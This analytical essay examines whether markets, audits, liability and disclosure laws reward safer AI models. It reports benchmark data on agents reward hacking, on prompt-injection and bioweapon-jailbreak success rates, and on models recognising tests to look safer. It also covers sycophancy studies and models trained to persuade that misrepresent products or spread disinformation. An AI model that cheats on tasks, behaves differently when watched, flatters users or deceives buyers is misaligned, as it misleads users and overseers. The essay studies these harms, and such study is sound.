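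Clark and Hadfield's system would require every developer to hire a regulator, but SB 813 does not require anyone to undergo an audit. It allows auditors to accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from offering more money for a favorable result, but under a fixed fee a careless auditor earns as much as a careful one. A developer that dislikes this year's result can also hire a more lenient auditor next year.

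The law partly addresses this by requiring the agency to create procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Losing the designation would work like the penalty in the vigilant scheme if the agency discovers the bad audits.

Developers may volunteer for an audit if customers or insurers ask for one, or if it helps them in court. Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813* indicates that an early draft might have protected developers of certified models from liability. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A legal shield would have attracted more developers, but it would also have made a lenient auditor much more valuable to them. The final version reduces the temptation to seek out a lenient auditor, but it also gives developers less reason to take part.

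A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry. Auditors must avoid financial interests that would impair their judgement and may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing.

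An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the client can wait until the audit ends. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that AI auditing is still developing and that audits are costly, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly.

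Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The White House accord, which followed later that month, is voluntary, so a company that abandons the audits it promised risks little beyond its reputation. Developers can decline both the accord and SB 813, so neither creates the floor that Adler wants.

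### Procurement

A large buyer can set a minimum standard by refusing to buy models that don't meet it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million to build, and a government that requires it offers a contract with a profit of $50 million. The developer builds the safeguard even if no other customer would pay for it. If it then sells the same model to its other customers, they get the safeguard too.

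The United States military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, already influences its suppliers in this way. Tomei and colleagues describe its cybersecurity certification scheme, which sets three levels of requirements and verifies that contractors meet them. Private companies can do the same, as Apple and Walmart do with their suppliers' working conditions and environmental standards. CNAS hopes that businesses will copy governments' requirements for AI. It also expects governments to weigh catastrophic risks more heavily than other buyers do, because governments bear more of the losses.

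Requirements for AI are less developed. Tomei and colleagues argue that public procurement outside defence urgently needs standards, and that buyers first need measures of safety and reliability that apply across different systems. Until such measures exist, a government that asks for a "safe" model will mostly have to accept the developer's word. Tomei and colleagues suggest a process like the one American regulators use for medical devices, which speeds up approval for a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That may suit small updates better than new frontier models, whose main selling point is that they can do things earlier models couldn't.

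Strict requirements also make it harder for new developers to enter the market. A $5 million compliance programme is a minor expense for OpenAI but could exclude a small newcomer. Adler's floor would also have this problem if proving compliance cost every developer about the same amount.

Governments don't always want more safeguards. CNAS warns that they may press developers to relax guardrails for military or law enforcement use, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example. Procurement gives the largest buyer more influence, which helps the public only if that buyer's aims are good.

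### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay damages to the people its model injures. In the earlier example with informed buyers, the developer builds the $6 safeguard only if it expects to pay more than $3 in damages for the $5 of harm to outsiders.

Suppose the law grants victims full compensation, but only half of them sue and only half of those win. The developer then expects to pay 1.25 dollars, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it leaves the safeguard out. Generous damages give developers little reason to add safeguards if victims cannot tell which model harmed them or cannot prove it.

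Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if victims can prove that it failed to take reasonable care. CNAS points out that experts have not agreed on the best practices for testing AI, which makes it hard for courts to decide what reasonable care is. An accident may also involve the developer, another company that built a product on its model, and the user, and there is little guidance on how to divide the blame among them. CNAS wants governments and industry to define best practices that courts can use as a benchmark.

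Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends this rule for a subset of AI harms, but suggests lighter rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

Frazier's objection that liability encourages developers to keep to familiar methods applies more strongly to negligence than to strict liability. If courts judge developers by established best practices, a developer that tries an unusual but safer method takes a legal risk. Under strict liability, the same developer pays less because it causes less harm. Strict liability can still hold back useful products. If a medical model prevents many injuries but causes a few, its developer pays for the injuries it causes but cannot charge for all the benefits.

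American law on liability for AI remains unsettled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to recent legal scholarship cited by CNAS, it probably does not protect generative AI, because the model produces the content itself. In May 2026, courts were considering several cases in which people had killed themselves or others after intensive conversations with chatbots. CNAS would prefer Congress to clarify the law in advance but thinks clarity is more likely to come from such cases. Developers would then be unsure for some time what they will have to pay.

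Lawsuits related to generative AI are increasing. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, cites data showing more than 700 in the United States between 2020 and 2025. This count of filings does not show how much developers have paid or whether they changed their models as a result.

### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

A court cannot collect more money than a company has. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and an $80 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected damage. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million. A developer that cares only about money will therefore not build the safeguard, even if the law holds it fully liable.

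The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. BP was large enough to survive, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt and left much of the bill unpaid. Tomei and colleagues use the case to show how investors can improve a company's conduct, since BP's investors demanded that it disclose more about its risks. But these demands came after the spill, so the case is better evidence that investors react to disasters than that they prevent them.

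One remedy is compulsory insurance, which Weil and colleagues propose for certain uses of AI. It makes the insurer's money available to victims as well as the developer's, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the model beforehand. But a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore suggests several arrangements for the most extreme risks:

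- *A developers' mutual.* Frontier developers would insure one another. Each would then lose money if another member were careless, so they would have a reason to check each other's safety. CNAS would also protect some safety coordination from competition law, which might otherwise treat it as collusion.
- *Catastrophe bonds.* Investors lend money and lose it if a specified disaster occurs. This can pay out quickly, but the contract has to define the disaster in advance. Tomei and colleagues warn, citing the CrowdStrike incident, that the terms may not match the actual losses.
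- *A government backstop.* Taxpayers would cover losses above a certain limit. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but developers would have less reason to avoid the largest disasters unless they paid a fee based on their risk.

Better insurance also can't compensate anyone for a disaster that nobody survives. Even for a smaller catastrophe, insurers would have few past cases to estimate the risk from. These institutions are likely to work best for harms that are common enough to provide data and small enough for somebody to pay for. For other harms, a safety requirement has to take effect before the developer releases the model, and in some cases before training begins.

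## Can buyers tell which models are safe?

Audits and insurance matter because buyers often cannot judge a model's safety for themselves. A few hours of use will show how fast a model is and how well it writes. Buyers can judge its reliability only after checking a lot of its work, and they may never discover hidden aims or rare dangerous behaviour. Economists use the term "credence quality" for a property that buyers cannot verify even after purchase. The usual example is car repair, where the owner cannot tell whether the car needed the new part.

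### What using a model reveals

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *n* exceeds about 3/*p*. A buyer who has checked 300 tasks without finding a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the buyer would need 3 million tasks without a failure.

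Buyers also have to check many tasks to compare two models, especially when mistakes are rare. If one model makes mistakes in 5% of tasks and the other in 7%, a buyer has to check about 200 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of picking the better one. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.07%, the buyer has to check about 21,000 from each. In the earlier example, both drug makers steered the doctor once her chance of picking the better model fell below 60%. Developers may likewise gain few customers by reducing mistakes this rare, even if customers are careful.

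These figures assume that the buyer notices every failure. A customer can easily miss one if, as Redwood Research argues, models often pursue apparent success. The doctor whose chatbot steers her towards the sponsor's drug sees a plausible recommendation, and if the patient recovers slowly, she cannot tell whether the other drug would have worked better. Somebody has to test the model on many cases with known answers, or examine how the developer trained it, because using it for longer does not solve this problem.

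A trial covers only the version the buyer tried, and developers release new models so often that the results quickly go out of date. A provider can also change how it runs an existing model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely to save money.

### What developers disclose

The most detailed public source on a new model is usually its system card, the document in which the developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. The developer chooses the tests and decides how much to explain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies usually publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but often leave out details that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

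System cards are hard to compare because developers use different tests. Suppose one developer reports that its model refused 99% of harmful requests, and another reports 96%. If the first used blunt requests and the second used requests disguised by skilled attackers, the second model may well be safer. Common tests would solve this, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers rarely report how frontier models perform on benchmarks for responsible AI. For fairness, privacy and explainability, nobody has the standardised data needed to track progress.

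California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some disclosure. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report that describes its intended uses and restrictions and summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risks. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, notes that the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but customers cannot sue to enforce the disclosure rules, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

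The penalties give buyers some reason to believe the reports, but they don't make the reports comparable, because the law sets no particular standards for them, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, described in the analysis as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A shop will therefore learn little from the reports about whether its chatbot might invent a refund policy.

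Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, according to the National Law Review. Such a report could be a buyer's best evidence of hidden aims, but the public cannot request it because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that state agencies must consider the risk of exposing trade secrets or security weaknesses. From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries, from which buyers may learn that a model deceived its developer, but not which model.

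Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* suggests that companies using AI could review the published documents and require developers by contract to provide them. A large customer might also ask for details of incidents, but a person with a $20 subscription lacks the bargaining power to make such demands.

The EU's rules also send some information to the public and some to officials. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give technical information to companies that build on the models. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send detailed reports on the most serious risks to the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

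These laws seem to have led companies to publish more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not published full frameworks by June 2026, and the index urges them to do so.

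### Grading the companies

Wan and colleagues score each company's transparency by asking 100 questions about what it discloses about the resources used to build its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

However, much of the fall may come from changes to the questions. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed, and only 7 prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Companies that prepare reports tend to score much higher.

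Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained among the most transparent companies. The index is weak evidence of a steep decline, but it does not show an improvement.

The three highest scorers (IBM with 95, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. Business customers may ask more questions than consumers do, which could explain the high scores. But the top three are also not frontier developers, so they probably have fewer secrets a rival would want.

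A transparent company can still have a dangerous model. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) emphasises that a transparency score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is, so a developer that reports a serious flaw gets the point for reporting it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades safety practices more broadly. It gathers evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then grade each company in six domains, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Alibaba and Z.ai got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

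OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek received higher grades in the previous edition, in December 2025, while Meta received a lower one. The order at the top has been more stable. OpenAI had already overtaken Google DeepMind by July 2025, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

The top three companies all got their best grades for sharing information, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for each of the other two. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which means preparation for the most extreme risks. If the panel is right, buyers can learn quite a lot about the leading companies' safety work, including that it is inadequate.

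The index has limits as a buying guide. Panel members choose their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a divided panel. The index also considers military partnerships, which matter to society but reveal little about a coding assistant's reliability. It grades companies rather than the individual models customers choose between.

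### The same test for every model

Buyers can compare models directly if someone gives every model the same test. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index provides such a comparison for general capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the lead with a score of 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Both companies cite the index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

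Gray Swan, an AI security company, is trying to provide something similar for safety with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though not every model had taken every test. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between the models, with open-weight models doing worst.

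One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score without properly doing the task. The table combines results from Gray Swan with others reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and adds the Future of Life Institute's grade for each developer.

| Model | Developer | Developer's safety grade | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
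| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | C | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | C | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | C | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | F | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | C | 62.8% |

Google's results range from 8% to 63%, so a developer's grade is a poor guide to a particular model. Small differences between models mean little because the benchmark averages only 25 scenarios. Always cheating in one scenario adds 4 percentage points to a model's score, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable.

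The ranking also depends on the hazard. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's files. Fakti.bg reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that wants to save money by having Kimi answer its email would benefit from knowing this, but would be unlikely to learn it from a week of ordinary use.

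Other results need more interpretation. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get forbidden help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 25% with Astra and 47% with Neon. After 100 attempts, it would be about 95% with Astra and over 99% with Neon. Astra's lower rate would therefore do little to stop a persistent attacker unless OpenAI noticed the attempts and closed the account.

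Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide part of their process. Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the industry. It advertises pre-release testing to frontier developers in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties do not show that the results are biased, and Nvidia's own model did very badly on prompt injection even though Nvidia helped introduce 12 of the tests.

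Government evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute do not depend on developers for revenue. They can test some models before release, but they usually need the developer's permission. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators assess their models before deployment. These evaluators also tend to publish findings about particular models or general trends, which are less useful to a buyer than a regular comparison of all the models on sale.

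### How scores mislead

Once customers rely on a score, developers have a reason to raise it by any available means. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

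Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions raises the reported score even if no version is better than the others. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the luckiest of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. The leaderboard site also did not guarantee that customers could use the version it listed.

The large companies also received more data from the site. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company can therefore climb the leaderboard partly by learning what Arena users tend to ask.

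Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of these models seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclose this interest. Their evidence ends in April 2025, so the site's rules may have changed since. Even a fair leaderboard would only show which answers people prefer, not which model is safe.

Overlap between training data and test questions can also inflate scores. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve half of the others. It scores 65%, but a customer should expect it to solve only 50% of new problems. Because developers do not adequately disclose the overlap, customers cannot correct for it.

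Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 20. It scores 80% if the evaluator counts cheating as success, 60% if the evaluator counts it as failure, and 75% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. A results table that does not explain this choice may rank a model first because it cheats the most.

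A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Consider two models that each take a safety test:

- *Model A* misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and never recognises tests. Its measured rate is 2%.
- *Model B* misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate is 1%.

A buyer who trusts the test chooses model B, which is two and a half times as likely to misbehave. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, so this error could favour the most advanced models. Anthropic has evidence that test awareness had only a small effect on its own results, but this does not rule out the error for other companies' models.

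OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as part of the broader question of whether fixed tests predict behaviour outside the test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and deployment, simulates deployment, and runs audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use probably gives a more realistic picture than a fixed test, but only the developer can see most of that activity, so buyers again have to rely on its account.

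People can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns against inferring that a system has expert-level mathematical reasoning because it solves olympiad problems. People can make the same mistake with safety results. When an article names the "most honest" models based on how often they cheat in 25 scenarios, readers still don't know whether those models will give honest advice about a pension.

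### Is the information improving?

In January 2026, Frazier called consumer knowledge "arguably improving", citing independent research on model behaviour, new laws such as SB 53, and greater openness by developers. Independent research has since become more useful to buyers, who can now look up how dozens of models did on the same safety tests. SB 53 has also given developers legal reasons to publish their assessments, though these don't follow a common standard.

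His claim about developers' openness is much weaker. Wan and colleagues found that transparency was low, and they did not expect market forces to improve it for many of the least transparent topics. This is a problem for an argument that relies on the market to reward safety.

Frazier also observes that many Americans seem attentive to the risks of AI and may therefore demand safer products. But people can worry about AI without knowing which products are safer. They might choose the most familiar brand or avoid AI altogether, and neither choice rewards a developer for having the best safeguards.

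He thinks that "perhaps the largest informational gap" concerns the risks of *not* using AI. His examples include Waymo's driverless cars and a patch developed by Emory University and the Georgia Institute of Technology that predicts when outdoor workers may overheat. If people do not know how many workers the patch could protect, they may refuse it because of a smaller risk to privacy.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases. If its users would otherwise search the web and reach a dangerous conclusion in 5% of cases, avoiding the chatbot would harm three more people in every hundred. If they would otherwise ask a nurse who gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases, using the chatbot would harm one more. Buyers therefore need to know how the alternative performs, which they can't learn from tests that only compare models with one another.

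Still, Frazier gives little reason to think that this gap is the largest. He expects outdated privacy laws to hold back the patch, and better-informed customers could not change those laws on their own. Waymo's safety record is the company's own claim, so the public needs independent evidence there too. Developers have a strong reason to advertise what people miss by not using AI, and much less reason to advertise their models' faults. Many people already use AI, so its benefits are fairly well known.

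More important for his argument, knowing the risks of avoiding AI helps people decide whether to use it, but not whether to choose Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. If customers know the benefits of AI but not the differences between models, they will buy more AI from both safe and unsafe developers.

### The large firm and the individual

If a company's 10,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, the company sends 200,000 requests daily. If a failure occurs once in a million requests, the company will encounter one about every five working days, while an individual making 20 requests a day would encounter one about every 137 years. The company can also keep records, hire specialists to attack the model, and compare how several providers handle the same work. Many companies already use models from several developers, so this comparison adds little cost.

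Smaller firms have much less reason to do this. At the median spending in Ramp's data, a firm with 50 employees pays about $800 a month for AI. If checking a task takes five minutes, comparing two models on 200 tasks each would take about 33 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs about as much as two months of AI. The firm could save the money if a larger company published its own results, but a large company has little reason to help its competitors choose a model.

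For large firms, the information condition is therefore largely met for effectiveness and ordinary reliability. It is partly met for known hazards such as prompt injection, because these firms can combine public tests with their own. It is not met for hidden aims or very rare disasters. The firms' trials also focus on harm to themselves, so they may miss harm to outsiders.

Individuals can judge a model's speed, its style and the answers they can check. For everything else, they depend on developers' claims, news reports and rankings that few have time to examine. For individuals, the condition is met for effectiveness only on tasks where they can recognise a good result. It is mostly unmet for safety, although anyone can now look up a few useful comparisons for free.

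## Do buyers prefer aligned models?

Information about safety changes a market only if buyers act on it. A shopper may know which coffee is fair trade and still buy the cheaper one, because both taste the same and the benefit goes to a farmer abroad. Buyers have a selfish reason to pay for a model that is aligned with the user, because one that cheats on its tests or hides its mistakes serves them badly. They have less reason to pay for alignment with society because, as with fair trade coffee, much of the benefit goes to outsiders.

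Frazier relies on this selfish reason when he expects large corporate buyers to prefer a demonstrably safer model, "all else equal". But rival models usually differ in capability too. Suppose model A completes 70 of 100 tasks and falsely reports success on 2 others, while model B completes 60 and makes no false reports. If a completed task is worth $10 to the customer and a false report costs $30, A is worth $640 and B is worth $600. The customer buys A, and would choose B only if a false report cost more than $50. Similarly, in 2025 people noticed that some new reasoning models lied to them, but used them anyway because they could do more.

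Buyers also have a weaker selfish reason to prefer an aligned model if a misaligned one behaves well in everyday use and would act against them only in rare, important cases. The aligned model then gives them no daily benefit, but they might still pay to avoid the risk if researchers kept catching misaligned models carrying out harmful plans in tests.

### What people say and what they choose

People can think AI is dangerous for society and still find it useful themselves, so general concern about AI is a poor guide to what they will buy. A choice experiment is more informative because participants have to give something up to get a safer model. If half of them choose the safer model when it costs $3 a month more than an otherwise identical one, the typical participant values the extra safety at about $3 a month.

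Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report a choice experiment without prices. The experiment concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. They first asked 228 Americans what support they would want from either someone close to them or an AI when discussing a personal problem. People valued understanding and praise much more from a friend or relative than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both.

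In a later experiment, 500 other people described a personal problem to three unlabelled chatbots. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but one supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% of participants most wanted to continue with the one that supported their views, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

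People may therefore go to an AI for advice but choose the one that makes them feel understood. However, the two experiments used different questions and different participants, and three exchanges leave little time to judge advice. Since 45% of participants chose the neutral or challenging model, a market with varied models could serve people who want honest criticism, though it would also give the majority the flattery they chose.

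### An update that users liked

User approval can mislead a developer, as it did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

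Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

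OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had caused the problem by focusing too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily and to let users choose among several default personalities. On 2 May, it added that it would block future releases over behavioural problems even if user tests looked good.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, partly because of user feedback, which could be evidence that the market corrects such problems. But this flattery was unusually obvious, and a milder version might have passed the same tests without causing a backlash. OpenAI also decided that it must sometimes overrule its users' approval, which suggests it no longer considered that approval a sufficient guide.

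In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who regarded GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. The users who objected may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or familiar way of working rather than its flattery, and they were not asking for the April version. Even so, customer pressure led OpenAI to restore a model that flattered users more than its replacement did.

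### Flattery without a backlash

Models that caused no public outcry flatter their users too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. These models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

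Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four of these conflicts, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. The table compares people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

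| | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effect also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

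Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. After discussing a real conflict, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot with similar questions. A developer that relied on these ratings would conclude the flattering model was the better product.

The ratings do not prove that people knowingly want flattery. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may have liked it because they thought it was impartial. Nobody told them beforehand that it had instructions to take their side. A warning might have changed their ratings, but telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce the influence of its flattery, even though they trusted the AI less than a supposed human adviser.

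The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault. The critical chatbot therefore probably condemned some people who had done nothing wrong and so had good reason to prefer the other one. This matters less for the imagined conflicts, where the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

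Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They recommend pre-release audits of model behaviour, which would help even if buyers never learned to recognise flattery.

### Winning customers, voters and followers

The theorem on competing providers assumes that users choose the model that serves them best. But the simulated audiences El and Zou used to train Qwen and Llama could reward an attractive message whether or not it was true. For each setting, the table shows the gain and the harm from training the models on the audience's comments as well as its choices.

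| Setting | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
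| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in election messages also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% with Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% with Llama. On social media, both models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

The gains and harms were not closely linked. After training, Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often but won hardly any extra customers, while Llama gained followers and spread less disinformation. The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger than it is. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

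One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A shopper may prefer that pitch to a vaguer one, but presumably wants it to be true. In another example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article reported at least 78. Readers could not have noticed the change without the article. In both examples, the audience could reward dishonesty without liking or recognising it.

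But the seller buys the model, and the seller's interests differ from the shopper's. In 1,000 contests with the untrained Llama, the trained version wins about 59 more sales than an even split. At a profit of $20 per sale, those extra sales are worth about $1,190. The trained model also produces about three more misleading pitches per 1,000, so the seller profits from using it unless each additional misleading pitch costs more than about $370 in refunds, fines or lost reputation. American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, but a seller who expects few penalties has a reason to prefer the more misleading model.

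### Business buyers and Grok

A company that buys AI for its own work has more reason to resist flattery. If a chatbot praises an analyst's faulty forecast, the analyst may be pleased, but the company loses money. The company can judge the model by the accuracy of forecasts rather than by how its staff feel about the conversation. It loses this advantage if it only asks employees which model they like best, which is the mistake OpenAI made with its test users.

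Some AI providers offer unlimited indemnities, which suggests that businesses care about losses they would otherwise have to bear themselves. But an indemnity covers the losses from a failure without preventing it, so a customer who has one may care less about choosing a safer model. Some Claude users disliked the guardrails on Fable 5, which suggests that customers can value reliability without wanting every safeguard. Surveys of procurement managers may not show this distinction, because a manager who ranks "security" highly may be thinking of the company's data rather than the model's behaviour.

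Frazier predicts that companies may be slower to adopt Grok than ChatGPT, but he gives no sales figures to support this. Cautious buyers do have reasons to hesitate over Grok, which posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler in July 2025, and produced sexualised images of real people without their consent around the start of 2026.

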